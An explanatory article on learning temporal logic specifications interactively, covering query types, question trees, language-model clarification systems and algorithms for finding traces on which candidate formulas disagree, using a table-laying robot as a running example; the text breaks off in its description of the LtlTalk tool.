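# Asking people questions to choose between candidate temporal logic specifications

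## Why several formulas fit the same examples

A temporal logic specification is a formula that holds for some sequences of events and fails for others. Engineers write such formulas to specify what a program or robot has to do over time, for instance eventually reach the charging station and never enter the stairwell. Software can then check a run against the formula, plan a run that satisfies it, or reward a learning agent for satisfying it. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) describes writing formulas by hand as tedious and error-prone, and surveys a decade of attempts to infer them from examples of wanted and unwanted behaviour instead.

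A learner of this kind usually ends up with several formulas that fit every example the person has shown it but classify some unseen executions differently. One remedy is for the learner to show the person one of these executions and ask whether it is acceptable. The answer rules out some of the formulas. Whoever answers is the *teacher*, and the formula that expresses what the person wants is the *target*.

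### Traces and formulas

A robot lays a table. At each step it puts down one object, chosen from a plate, a bowl and a fork, and it puts down each object at most once. This example adapts one from Shah, Wadhwania and Shah's *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020). A *proposition* is a basic fact that is true or false at each step. The three propositions here are p, b and f, which are true at the steps where the robot puts down the plate, the bowl and the fork, respectively. A *trace* is a finite sequence of steps, each listing the propositions true at that step. Putting down the plate and then the bowl gives the trace {p}; {b}, or "p then b" for short. The robot can produce only 16 traces, counting the one in which it does nothing, so a reader can check every claim about the example by hand.

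Linear temporal logic, LTL, adds operators about time to the ordinary "not" and "and". Amir Pnueli proposed it in 1977 for reasoning about programs, and its standard reading is over infinite traces. Laying a table ends, so the version that matters here is LTLf, the same language read over finite traces. In 2013 De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, set out its syntax and semantics:

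φ ::= p | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | X φ | φ U φ

where p stands for any proposition. The rest are abbreviations: F φ is short for true U φ, and G φ for ¬F ¬φ. "Or" and "implies" come from "not" and "and" in the usual way.

| Formula | Holds at step i when | On the trace p then b |
|---|---|---|
| p | p is in the list for step i | true at the first step only |
| ¬φ (not) | φ fails at step i | ¬f is true at both steps |
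| φ ∧ ψ (and) | φ and ψ both hold at step i | p ∧ ¬b is true at the first step |
| X φ (next) | there is a step i+1, and φ holds there | X b is true at the first step |
| φ U ψ (until) | ψ holds at some step j ≥ i, and φ holds at every step from i up to but not including j | ¬b U p is true at the first step |
| F φ (eventually) | φ holds at step i or at some later step | F b is true at both steps |
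| G φ (always) | φ holds at step i and at every later step | G ¬f is true at both steps |

A trace *satisfies* a formula if the formula holds at its first step. Equivalently, the formula *accepts* the trace; otherwise it *rejects* it.

Some of this differs from what the English words suggest. "No bowl until the plate is down" could describe a dinner at which no plate ever appears, but ¬b U p is false on such a trace because "until" requires its right-hand side to happen. X φ is false at the last step whatever φ is, since there is no next step. G F b means that b happens again and again over an infinite trace, but over a finite trace it means only that b holds at the last step. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that F G b means the same thing over a finite trace.

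### One demonstration, four candidates

The robot has watched a person lay the table once: p then b. A formula is *consistent* with a set of labelled traces if it accepts every trace labelled acceptable and rejects every trace labelled unacceptable. With one demonstration and no rejected traces, consistency asks only that the formula accept p then b. Each of these four does:

| | Formula | In words | p then b | b alone | b then p | p, b, then f |
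|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F b | the bowl goes down at some point | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| 2 | F b ∧ F p | the bowl and the plate both go down, in either order | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| 3 | F b ∧ (¬b U p) | the bowl goes down, and the plate goes down before it | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| 4 | F b ∧ G ¬f | the bowl goes down and the fork never does | accepts | accepts | accepts | rejects |

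A formula that agrees with every label and demonstration so far is a *candidate formula*. The *version space* is the set of all candidates in the class of formulas the learner searches. The term goes back to *Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977), which describes a program that learned rules in chemistry and eliminated every rule that conflicted with a new training instance. The table-laying example treats the four formulas above as the whole version space, but a real one would be larger.

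Two formulas are *equivalent* if they accept exactly the same traces. G ¬f and ¬F f are equivalent, for instance, so a learner loses nothing by discarding either. Formulas that are not equivalent may still agree on every trace the robot can produce. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) calls this equivalence relative to an environment. For example, F(p ∧ F b), "the plate goes down and the bowl goes down then or later", differs from candidate 3 on the trace b, p, b. But this robot has only one bowl, so the two formulas agree on all 16 traces it can produce. In the paper's simulated taxi, "deliver the passenger" and "pick the passenger up, then deliver" are the same task because no delivery can happen without a pickup.

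The four candidates in the table specify different tasks, but all four accept the demonstration, so it cannot distinguish between them. Showing p then b ten more times would not help, for the same reason.

More varied demonstrations can show that a formula is too strict but not that it is too loose, because a demonstration eliminates only the formulas that reject it. Every trace that satisfies candidate 2, 3 or 4 also satisfies F b. If the target is one of those three, correct demonstrations will therefore never eliminate F b, however varied they are. If the person wanted only a bowl, a single demonstration of b then f would eliminate every candidate except F b, but people who lay the table the same way every evening don't provide that variety.

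The learner could return the smallest consistent formula, as many passive learners do (those that work from a fixed set of examples and ask no questions). Among the four candidates that is F b, but if the class contains the formula "true", which accepts everything, "true" is smaller still. Neider and Roy call learning from positive examples alone inherently ill-posed for this reason. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (Roy, Gaglione and colleagues, 2022) instead fixes a maximum size and looks for a consistent formula such that no other consistent formula within that size accepts a strict subset of its traces. In the table this leaves a tie between candidates 3 and 4, since both accept fewer traces than F b and neither implies the other. The paper also cites Mark Gold's 1967 theorem, which rules out exact identification from positive examples for LTLf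 as a whole, even with unlimited examples.

A probabilistic learner can get some information from repeated demonstrations. *Bayesian Inference of Temporal Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) gives stricter formulas a higher likelihood when a demonstration satisfies them, with a factor of two for each clause joined by "and". If only the bowl mattered, it would be something of a coincidence for the plate to turn up every time. Under this rule, each showing of p then b doubles the odds of F b ∧ F p against F b, so five showings multiply them by 32. But candidates 2, 3 and 4 have two clauses each, so the same five showings don't change the odds among those three. The rule also assumes that the person reaches for the plate because the task requires it. Someone who would be happy with the bowl alone, but reaches for the plate first out of habit, produces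 the same data, and the learner grows confident in the wrong formula. In the 2018 experiments, on a simulated route with five places to visit, the true formula was among the five most probable once the learner had ten or more demonstrations, but a robot would still have to act on one of the five.

Suppose the robot shows one more execution, in which it places only the bowl, and asks whether that would be an acceptable way to lay the table. F b and F b ∧ G ¬f accept this execution, while F b ∧ F p and F b ∧ (¬b U p) reject it. A "yes" eliminates the two formulas that require a plate, and a "no" eliminates the two that don't. The "no" rules out F b, which no correct demonstration could have done. One more question decides between the remaining two formulas. After a "no", the robot asks about b then p, which is acceptable unless the plate has to come first. After a "yes", it asks about p, b,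 then f, which is acceptable unless forks are forbidden.

A question of this form is a *membership query*, one of several kinds that a learner can ask a person. A trace that one formula accepts and another rejects is a *distinguishing trace*. If the person answers "no", the learner gains a negative example, and those are otherwise scarce. Neider and Roy note that collecting examples of bad behaviour from autonomous vehicles or medical devices may put people at risk. A person can label a simulated execution without anyone being hurt.

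Asking people questions to choose between formulas assumes that they can judge an execution without being able to write the formula. Roy and Huang's method relies on this assumption, but their experiments replace the person with a program that evaluates the target formula. The assumption seems reasonable for laying a table, but less obviously so for a trace of thirty steps.

### Where the candidates come from

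Demonstrations alone don't determine which class of formulas to consider, so researchers often define it with a template. Shah and colleagues (2018) build every formula by joining three kinds of clause: things that must always hold, subtasks that must eventually happen, and orderings between subtasks. All four table-laying candidates have this form. If even this narrow template can ban any object, require any object, and put any of them in order (adding "plate before fork" whenever it has "plate before bowl" and "bowl before fork"), 56 formulas fit the single demonstration p then b. Many of them are equivalent on this table, but they still describe 20 different tasks.

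Dropping the template makes the class of formulas far larger. Roy and Huang enumerate every formula up to a size limit, apart from some redundant forms, and keep those consistent with the labels. With three propositions and a limit of eight symbols, their program generated up to 5.1 million formulas in a run. However, the narrower class defined by a template may not contain the target formula, in which case every answer the person gives helps to choose among wrong formulas.

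Language is the other main source. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) describes large language models as widely used for turning instructions into formal language. A sentence can state what a demonstration can't show, such as that the fork doesn't matter. *L\*LM* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues, 2025), which learns automata rather than formulas, reports that methods working from demonstrations typically need a lot of data and that adding natural language improves this significantly. Gavran, Darulova and Majumdar (2020), in *Interactive Synthesis of Temporal Specifications from Examples and Natural Language*, started from one example trace and a description, then had the user choose among the remaining candidates.

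Sentences can be ambiguous too. "Put down the plate and the bowl" may or may not specify which to put down first. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues, 2026) discusses the command "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". Signal temporal logic is a relative of LTL for real-valued measurements and time limits. "While avoiding A" may apply to the whole command or only to reaching C. Most translators return a single formula, so they choose one reading without telling the user about the other. The paper's method keeps several parses and returns a scored set of formulas. A system could then show the user the trajectories that each formula allows.

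### What a wrong choice does

Given that command, a planner that uses the narrow reading may send the robot through A to reach B. This run satisfies the formula, but it violates the command if the person meant that the robot should never enter A.

In the table-setting example, a planner that minimises effort and works from F b will put down the bowl and stop, because F b does not require a plate. A learning agent rewarded for satisfying F b also gains nothing by fetching the plate, and more training will not correct this. A monitor that checks these runs against F b will pass them all. A formula that is too strict causes a milder problem. With F b ∧ G ¬f, the robot will not lay a fork even for someone who wants one.

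A robot that cannot ask questions can instead choose an execution that satisfies every candidate. Of the 16 traces, p then b is the only one that all four candidates accept, so repeating the demonstration is safe whichever of them is the target. In the 2020 paper, Shah and colleagues start from a similar planner, which looks for executions that satisfy as much of the learner's belief as possible, and they warn that it can over-constrain the task. The safe execution must also be available. If there is no clean plate, the robot can satisfy F b and F b ∧ G ¬f with the bowl alone, but it cannot complete the task under the other two candidates.

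## What a question can ask

A learner can ask a teacher whether a bowl on its own would be acceptable. It could also describe a whole task in words and ask whether the description is right, or ask whether a fork is ever allowed. The answers rule out different numbers of candidate specifications, and some of these questions are much harder than others for a person to answer correctly.

### Angluin's six queries

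*Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) defines six types of query about an unknown set. In the table-laying example, the unknown set L* contains the traces the person finds acceptable. The universal set U contains all 16 traces the robot can produce. A proposed set L contains the traces some formula accepts. The learner knows U, chooses L, and wants to find L*.

The table below lists each query with an example. The four candidates are 1 (a bowl), 2 (a bowl and a plate), 3 (a bowl, with the plate before it) and 4 (a bowl and no fork). The last two columns show which candidates remain after each answer.

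| Query | "Yes" means | Example | "Yes" leaves | "No" leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | the trace is in L* | Is b then p acceptable? | 1, 2, 4 | 3 |
| Equivalence | L = L* | Is the task exactly this: a bowl and a plate, in either order? | 2 | 1, 3, 4 |
| Subset | L ⊆ L* | Is every execution with a bowl and no fork acceptable? | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |
| Superset | L ⊇ L* | Does every acceptable execution include both a bowl and a plate? | 2, 3 | 1, 4 |
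| Disjointness | L ∩ L* is empty | Is every execution with a fork unacceptable? | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Exhaustiveness | L ∪ L* = U | Leaving aside executions without a bowl, is everything acceptable? | 1 | 2, 3, 4 |

The last column assumes a bare "no". For every query except membership, Angluin also has the teacher return a *counterexample*, a trace that proves the "no". She calls the version without one *restricted*. Suppose the plate has to go down first and the learner proposes "a bowl and a plate, in either order". Four of the 16 traces are counterexamples: b then p, and the three traces that add a fork to it. If the person answers with b then p, only candidate 3 remains, but if they answer with a trace that includes a fork, candidate 4 remains too, because it also rejects that trace. Angluin assumes nothing about which counterexample the teacher picks, so a learner has to be able to work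 with the less helpful ones.

A counterexample to a superset query is an acceptable execution that the proposed formula rejects, so it amounts to a new demonstration. One such counterexample can replace many labels. Angluin considers a target that contains exactly one of the 2ⁿ binary strings of length n. A learner that uses only membership, equivalence, subset and disjointness queries may need 2ⁿ − 1 queries to find that string (1,023 for strings of length ten), while a single counterexample to a superset query reveals it.

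Disjointness and exhaustiveness queries add little in temporal logic, because the negation of a formula is also a formula. "Is every execution with a fork unacceptable?" is both a disjointness query about F f and a superset query about G ¬f. Similarly, the exhaustiveness query in the table, about G ¬b, is also a subset query about F b. Neither type is useful when L is one of the four candidates, because the answer is always no. All four accept p then b, so none is disjoint from the target. All four also reject the execution in which the robot does nothing, so exhaustiveness fails. The examples therefore use F f and G ¬b, which the demonstration has already ruled out as targets.

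### What the person has to be able to do

To answer a membership query, a person has to judge one execution. Angluin thinks it is reasonable to ask an expert to classify cases that a learning system generates, but she questions whether the system can generate them. For example, to ask about X-rays of possible tumours, a program would have to simulate an image with exactly the features in question. She suggests that subset, superset or disjointness queries in a higher-level language may be more practical there.

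Equivalence queries are much harder to answer. A "yes" is correct only if the formula classifies every possible execution correctly, and Angluin doubts that a domain expert can be relied on to judge this. The notation is a further obstacle. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that even checking whether a generated formula matches the original requirement is hard without training in formal methods. Putting the formula in plain words removes the notation, but the person still has to work out which executions it allows. For example, someone who hears "a bowl and a plate, in either order" has to notice that this description allows forks.

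Superset and disjointness queries are often ordinary household questions, such as "does there have to be a plate?" or "can there be a fork?" A person who knows the rule can state it, and a person who doesn't can look for an exception. Ehud Shapiro's debugging system for Prolog programs, from the early 1980s, used questions of this kind, though the people who answered were programmers. In a case Angluin describes, the system asks whether a sorting procedure should give any result for the list [2,1], and the user says yes and supplies [1,2]. She classes this as a disjointness query.

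Subset queries are easier to get wrong, even in plain words. "Is anything with a bowl and no fork acceptable?" covers a bowl on its own and a bowl that goes down before the plate. The correct answer depends on executions people would never perform themselves, so someone picturing their usual place setting may well say yes. The exhaustiveness query in the table has the same problem. A learner could avoid descriptions altogether by showing two executions and asking which is better. Angluin's list does not include this type of question.

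### PROPEL's question tree

Requirements documents leave the same kind of gap as a demonstration. Smith, Avrunin and colleagues (2001), in *PROPEL*, give the example of an elevator that closes its doors after someone pushes a button. The sentence fits a common pattern, Response, in which an action must lead to a response. But it leaves six choices open:

- whether the button may be pushed several times before the doors close
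- whether the doors may close several times after a push
- whether anything else may happen in between
- whether the doors may close before the first push
- whether anyone has to push the button at all
- whether a later push requires the doors to close again

Each choice has two settings, so the sentence has 64 precise versions, and six answers are enough to pick one. PROPEL, short for "property elucidation", shows the choices as alternative phrases in restricted English, next to a diagram of an automaton with optional parts. When the user settles a choice in either view, the tool updates the other. The user ends up with a short paragraph of English and a *deterministic finite automaton* (DFA), a machine with finitely many states that accepts or rejects each finite trace.

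*Considering the Exceptional* (Phan, Avrunin and Clarke, 2008) describes a later version of the 2001 design that adds a question tree. The user first answers questions that select a pattern and the part of the execution where it applies. Each answer can open further questions, and the tool hides those that no longer matter. In one example, after a physician orders a blood transfusion, hospital staff must confirm that the patient has signed a consent form before they start the infusion. The remaining questions are whether a second infusion may follow and whether it needs its own confirmation. If the user rules out a second infusion, the question about its confirmation no longer matters.

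A tree for the table-laying task could start with "does there have to be a plate?" A "yes" would lead to "does the plate have to go down before the bowl?" and a "no" to "is a fork forbidden?" Two answers pick out one of the four candidates, the same number as with executions. The person never sees an execution, but has to know the rule and understand the words the same way as whoever wrote the tree.

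A question tree can prompt users to consider a case they had overlooked, such as elevator doors that close before anyone has pushed the button, but only if its designers included that case. Phan and colleagues found that specifications were often wrong because their writers had forgotten exceptional events. One property wrongly required staff to resume a transfusion after interrupting it for a suspected reaction, even though the physician may cancel the order. For this reason, the 2008 paper extends PROPEL with questions about exceptions. Showing the user an execution in which the physician cancels might also have exposed the mistake, if the learner's propositions included cancellation.

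Schön and colleagues also use a fixed catalogue of questions, but a trained model answers them from the instruction. The questions include whether the robot must never go to a certain place, how many such requirements there are, and which places they concern. The program joins the resulting pieces with "and". The person doesn't have to answer questions, but the model has to guess anything the instruction leaves out, such as whether the plate comes first.

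### A dialogue that fills in the blanks

*Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (Mohammadinejad, Thomason and Deshmukh, 2022) presents DialogueSTL, a system that combines a sentence, one or two demonstrations and a short dialogue. It works in a simulated grid world with a lamp, a door, a fire and some coloured cubes. In its formulas, F[0,15] means "at some point in the next 15 seconds".

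Given "turn on the lamp and pick up the cube", DialogueSTL splits the sentence at its verbs. It uses a small classifier to match each verb phrase to a proposition, and compares word meanings to match "and" to ∧. It always adds F as a possible operator because F is so common. It then lists the nine formulas it can build from these parts, with blanks for objects and time limits.

The system asks whether the two tasks have to happen in sequence. A "yes" removes six formulas and leaves these three, here without their time limits:

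- lampOn ∧ holdsCube
- lampOn ∧ F holdsCube
- F(lampOn ∧ F holdsCube)

The system looks in the sentence for the details it needs and asks the user for any it can't find, such as which cube to pick up and within how many seconds. If the classifier is unsure about a phrase, the system asks the user to reword it. The dialogue has four types of question, which cover order, objects, times and rewording.

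DialogueSTL uses demonstrations to make the final choice between formulas. It counts every incomplete beginning of a demonstration as unacceptable because, following Gavran and colleagues, it assumes that nobody demonstrates more than the task requires. It also makes membership queries by inserting delays into the demonstration and asking the user to label the results. The first two formulas require the lamp to be on at the first step, so the system selects the third. With its blanks filled in, that formula requires turning on the lamp within 15 seconds and then picking up the purple cube within another 10.

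Asking about a time limit directly takes fewer answers than having people label executions. If the limit could be any whole number of seconds from 1 to 60, finding it by showing executions could take six yes-or-no answers, while asking for it in words takes one.

Mohammadinejad and her coauthors tested DialogueSTL on ten commands and used GPT-3, a 2020 language model, to paraphrase each one. "Success" means the system returned exactly the reference formula.

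| Kind of command | Commands | Demonstrations | Average interactions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint ("don't hit walls") | 2 | 2 | 1.0 | 80–90% |
| Single task | 2 | 1 | 1.1 | 80–100% |
| Sequence of two tasks | 4 | 1 | 3.0–3.1 | 71–90% |
| Choice between two tasks | 2 | 2 | 1.1 | 81–100% |

These are old results from a small world with 15 propositions, and a program, not a person, answered the questions by looking up the correct answers in the true formula. Wrong answers therefore can't explain the failures, which reached 29% for "open the gate before picking up the green cube". Mohammadinejad and colleagues suggest that when no formula remains, the system may have split the sentence badly or matched a phrase to the wrong proposition or operator.

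A program that answers from the reference formula also can't detect errors in that formula. For "turn on the lamp before picking up the purple cube", the most frequent output was F[0,10](lampOn U[0,8] holdsCube). Under the LTLf definition of "until" given earlier, a robot can satisfy this by picking up the cube within ten seconds with the lamp off, because lampOn only has to hold at steps before the pickup, and there may be none. (Some definitions of signal temporal logic also require lampOn at the moment of the pickup, which excludes that run.) A person watching the run would probably have objected that the lamp was off.

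### Language models that ask for clarification

Recent systems use a language model to write the questions, so nobody has to prepare a tree in advance. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes vague requirements, which leave something out, from ambiguous ones, which have several readings. The system handles vague requirements first. A fine-tuned model checks for a missing time, number or logical connection, and a second model asks the user for it. The system adds the answer to the requirement and checks again until it finds nothing missing.

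To detect ambiguity, a classifier looks for unclear references and sentences with more than one reading. The system then samples several formulas for the same sentence, translates each back into English, compares the translations, and asks the user about the point on which they differ. This resembles choosing a question that separates candidates, except that the candidates are only the formulas the model sampled. If every sample contains the same misreading, the comparison won't prompt a question about it.

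Fang and colleagues report that ClarifySTL detects vagueness and ambiguity with an average accuracy of 90.9%, and that human evaluators judged 93.8% of defective requirements to have been clarified. GPT-4o produced much of the data for the detection tests by rewriting clear requirements to make them vague or ambiguous, so those defects may be tidier than the ones people produce. On two existing benchmarks, the system beat the best earlier model by 12.6 to 13.9% in "formula accuracy", which counts how many symbols match the reference formula, position by position. Under this measure, swapping "always" for "eventually" counts as only one wrong symbol, even though it can reverse the outcome of a check.

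The paper's own worked example shows how an answer can go astray. The requirement says that if signal x₁ exceeds 0.2 between seconds 10 and 150, then signal x₂ will decrease for the next 30 seconds. The system asks what value x₂ should decrease, and the user says 0.5. It asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user says when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The final formula is

F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5)

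Under the standard semantics, this formula requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds of the run whenever x₁ crosses its threshold, which does not reflect the user's answer about timing. The other question did not make clear whether it meant "decrease by" or "decrease to", and the formula treats 0.5 as an upper bound.

Questions about the wording can't catch errors of this sort, because the requirement is already clear when the model mistranslates it. Ye and Yin (2026) make this argument in *Feedback Makes Perfect* and question the user after the translation. Their system writes a formula, restates it in English, and asks the user to accept or correct it, for up to ten rounds. This is in effect an equivalence query in words, except that the user may reply with an explanation instead of a counterexample. In one session, the user wanted a projector blind to remain closed for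 five minutes. In the restatement, the blind was closed "at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user pointed out the difference, and the model replaced F with G.

When a language model played the user, this loop raised the accuracy of the strongest translators on 500 requirements from about 89% to over 99%. Ye and Yin also ran 280 sessions with people, 40 requirements on each of seven models. Participants accepted a formula in 202 of them, or 72.1%. The acceptance rate ranged from 7.5% with the smallest model to 100% with a 27-billion-parameter model, which needed 0.3 corrections per requirement.

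Acceptance does not establish that a formula is correct, because the participants judged the English restatement and never saw the formula. Two checks suggest that the restatements usually matched the formulas. Judgements based on the restatements agreed with expert labels in 398 of 400 cases, and experts found five errors in 634 formulas that the framework accepted. Neither check shows whether a person who reads an accurate restatement will notice what it omits.

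*ConformalNL2LTL* (2025) asks the user less often. It breaks the translation into a series of questions for a language model and estimates how uncertain each answer is. Uncertain cases go to a second model, and go to the user only if that model can't resolve them.

### Labels and explanations

Suppose the robot first asks whether b then f is acceptable, and the person says "no". Candidates 2, 3 and 4 remain, because the person could be objecting to the missing plate or to the fork. If the person says "no, there's no plate", only 2 and 3 remain. If they say "no, I don't want a fork", only 4 remains. When the person adds a few words to give a reason, the learner can ask at least one fewer question.

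Ye and Yin measured something close to this difference, again with a simulated user. The translator received either a correction that described the error or only a message that the formula was wrong and that it should try again. Corrections led to the right formula more often for all four models tested. A model with 7 billion parameters reached 76% with corrections and 50% without, while the strongest model reached 99.5% with corrections and 89.9% without. A label on a trace is more informative than this bare rejection of a whole formula, because it identifies the execution that the formula has to classify differently.

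The learner has to interpret the reason before using it. "I don't want a fork" might mean never, not without a plate, or not today. The learner's candidates may not include a formula for the right reading, and a translator that picks the wrong reading can eliminate the target. "b then f: unacceptable" needs no translation, because a program can evaluate every candidate on the trace and discard those that accept it.

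That check also guarantees that the answer has an effect, which prompting a language model does not. In another of Ye and Yin's sessions, the instruction had four parts: the robot should wait in a room, pick up food in a five-minute window, deliver it within two minutes, and stay below a speed limit. The user kept restating the missing parts, but from the fourth round to the tenth the model returned the same formula, which covered only the waiting. One trace in which the robot waits but never picks up food, labelled as unacceptable, would have ruled that formula out.

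## Constructing an execution on which two formulas disagree

The learner has to find a distinguishing trace before it can ask a useful membership query. For the table-laying robot, it can try all 16 traces. But if any combination of three propositions can hold at each step, there are more than a billion traces of length ten, and two formulas that agree on all of those may still disagree on a longer one. Roy and Huang describe two procedures that find a disagreement if there is one and otherwise prove that the formulas are equivalent.

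### Running two automata side by side

One procedure starts by turning both formulas into DFAs. For example, candidate 2 is F b ∧ F p (a bowl and a plate in either order), and candidate 3 is F b ∧ (¬b U p) (a bowl, with the plate before it). The DFA for candidate 2 tracks which of the two objects has appeared and accepts once both have. In the DFA for candidate 3, the outcome depends on which object appears first. If it is the plate, the DFA accepts once the bowl appears. If it is the bowl, the DFA enters a failed state that it can never leave.

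The *product* of the two automata runs both on the same trace at the same time. Each of its states is a pair of states, one from each automaton. Here, the product accepts when exactly one of the two automata accepts. It is also called the *symmetric-difference automaton*, because the symmetric difference of two sets contains whatever belongs to exactly one of them. The table lists every pair of states that the product can reach. It omits the fork because the fork doesn't affect either formula.

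| Pair | Candidate 2 has seen | Candidate 3 is | After {p} | After {b} | After {p, b} | Exactly one accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | neither object | waiting for the plate | B | C | D | no |
| B | the plate | waiting for the bowl | B | D | D | no |
| C | the bowl | failed | E | C | E | no |
| D | both objects | accepting | D | D | D | no |
| E | both objects | failed | E | E | E | yes |

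A shortest path from A to E goes through C and reads b, then p. The learner shows this trace. If the product had no reachable accepting state, the learner would have no trace to show and could discard one of the formulas without asking anybody.

### Working out what is left of a formula

Building both automata in full is wasteful if the formulas disagree after two steps. Roy and Huang's other procedure explores the same product but constructs only the states it reaches. It uses *formula progression*, which they take from work on planning. Given a formula and one step of a trace, progression returns the formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy. Every formula has an *end value*, which is 1 if the formula counts as satisfied when no steps are left and 0 otherwise.

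| Formula | What remains after step s | End value |
|---|---|---|
| p | true if p is in s, otherwise false | 0 |
| ¬p | false if p is in s, otherwise true | 1 |
| φ ∧ ψ | what remains of φ, and what remains of ψ | 1 if both are 1 |
| φ ∨ ψ | what remains of φ, or what remains of ψ | 1 if either is 1 |
| X φ | φ ∧ F true | 0 |
| φ U ψ | what remains of ψ, or (what remains of φ) ∧ (φ U ψ) | 0 |
| F φ | what remains of φ, or F φ | 0 |
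| G φ | what remains of φ, and G φ | 1 |

The constant "true" stays true and has end value 1, while "false" stays false and has end value 0. The F true in the row for X φ requires at least one more step. The row for "until" follows the operator's definition, which requires either that ψ holds now, or that φ holds now and the whole "until" formula holds at the next step.

Roy and Huang compare a U b with F b. Each step can contain a, b, both, or neither. If the first step contains neither, a U b becomes false because a failed before b occurred, but F b remains F b because b can still occur later. If the first step contains only a, both formulas stay the same. If it contains b, both become true.

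The search keeps a queue of pairs and takes the oldest one first. It skips any pair it has already seen. It also drops any pair whose two formulas are identical, since no continuation can separate them.

| Pair | Trace so far | End values | New pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a U b, F b) | no steps | 0 and 0 | (false, F b), after a step with nothing |
| (false, F b) | nothing | 0 and 0 | (false, true), after a step with b |
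| (false, true) | nothing, then b | 0 and 1 | none, because the search stops here |

The end values in the last row differ, so "nothing, then b" is a distinguishing trace. It satisfies F b because b happens eventually, but violates a U b because a did not hold while the robot was waiting. The search tries shorter traces first, so it returns a distinguishing trace of the shortest possible length.

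When two formulas are equivalent, the queue empties without the search finding a difference. For example, F b is equivalent to b ∨ X F b, which means "b now, or b at some later step". A step with b turns both into true. A step without b leaves F b from the first and F b ∧ F true from the second. These look different but have the same end value, and one more step makes them identical. The queue is then empty after only two pairs, which proves the equivalence.

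Progression can make formulas longer. After a step without b, G F b becomes F b ∧ G F b, and another such step gives F b ∧ F b ∧ G F b. The program therefore rewrites each formula in a normal form that removes duplicates. This leaves only finitely many formulas, so the search always ends.

In the worst case, the number of pairs grows doubly exponentially with the size of the two formulas. For a U b and F b, the general bound is 2⁴⁸, or about 281 trillion pairs, although the search above needed only three. Roy and Huang's program first checks a fixed pool of short traces, which for three propositions contains every trace of up to four steps. This pool is enough to separate the formulas in most comparisons. Otherwise, the program runs the progression search, up to a limit of 100,000 states. When automata replaced progression, the learner asked the same questions and took at most 13% longer.

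De Giacomo and Vardi's observation that G F b and F G b are equivalent holds for every trace with at least one step. Under Roy and Huang's end values, however, G F b is true and F G b is false on a trace with no steps. The search therefore returns the empty trace at once, and the learner would have to ask whether an execution in which nothing happens is acceptable. That question is sensible for some tasks, but here the answer wouldn't help determine how b should behave.

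### Executions that can happen

Eight traces of length two separate candidates 2 and 3 if the fork may appear as well. In one of them, the robot puts down the bowl and the fork together, then the plate and the bowl together. But the robot places one object at a time and has only one bowl, so it can perform only one of the eight, b then p. Somebody shown an impossible execution may reject it for that reason alone, and the learner would wrongly treat the rejection as a judgement about the task.

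The search can follow a model of the environment so that it considers only steps that some action can produce. Roy and Huang represent the environment as a finite set of states with the actions that lead from one to another. The search then tracks the environment's state and the two progressed formulas. The table-laying environment has eight states, one for each set of objects already on the table, and the model reduces the possible first steps from eight to three.

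This search can't separate formulas that disagree only on traces that never occur, which are the ones equivalent relative to the environment. To state the condition exactly, write L(φ) for the set of traces that φ accepts, L(E) for the traces that environment E can produce, and △ for symmetric difference. Then φ and ψ are equivalent relative to E if

L(E) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅

The simulated taxi mentioned earlier comes from Taxi, a standard test problem for learning agents. In Roy and Huang's version, p is true while the passenger is in the taxi, and g is true once the taxi has delivered them. "Reach the goal" is F g, and "pick up, then reach the goal" is F(p ∧ F g). Without an environment, a one-step execution in which only g is true satisfies the first formula but not the second. In Taxi, the search checks the reachable combinations of environment state and formulas and finds no disagreement,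 so the learner discards one formula without asking a question.

This ambiguity is harmless as long as the taxi world stays the same, because a monitor gives the same verdict on every run with either formula, and a planner has the same successful runs to choose from. It also stays harmless if some runs become impossible, for instance because a road closes, since removing runs can't create a disagreement.

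Adding possibilities to the environment can create an execution on which two formulas disagree. Suppose passengers can now walk to their destination, and g is true however they get there. F g accepts a run in which the taxi stays parked while the passenger walks, but F(p ∧ F g) rejects it. The person might want either formula. A learner biased toward smaller formulas would have kept F g without anyone noticing that there was a choice. The table-laying robot has the same problem if someone gives it a second bowl, because F(p ∧ F b) and candidate 3 then disagree on the execution b, p, b.

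Such coincidences are common in restricted environments. Roy and Huang's learner discarded about 300 rival formulas per run as equivalent in its environments, compared with 12 to 20 when any trace was possible. For example, the agent in their simulated office always starts at the same unmarked spot, so any formula that requires it to start at a marked location is equivalent to "false". A learner could store the formulas it discards for this reason and compare them again when the environment changes, though this would take some memory and perhaps a few more questions.

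Following the environment also requires somebody to supply a model of it, and feasible traces can be long. In these experiments, some disagreements appeared only on traces of 14 to 26 steps. The program stops searching after 30 actions. If it hasn't found a disagreement by then, it skips the rival formula without having shown that the two formulas are equivalent.

### LtlTalk invents a world for each question

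An execution can also be possible in some world without being possible in the current one. Gavran and colleagues used this in LtlTalk, their 2020 tool for teaching commands to a simulated robot. The robot moves over a grid of wet and dry tiles and picks up coloured shapes. If LtlTalk can't parse a command, the user steers the robot through one example. LtlTalk then searches for formulas that fit the example and the command, and the user judges new executions until one formula is left.

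LtlTalk derives negative examples from this one demonstration using two assumptions about effort. The first, the *principle of no excessive trace*, which DialogueSTL borrowed, is that the demonstration would be unacceptable if it stopped at any earlier point. The second, the *principle of no excessive effort*, is that the user would not pick up more than the task requires. So if the user picks up two items at once, LtlTalk treats the same run with only one of them as unacceptable.

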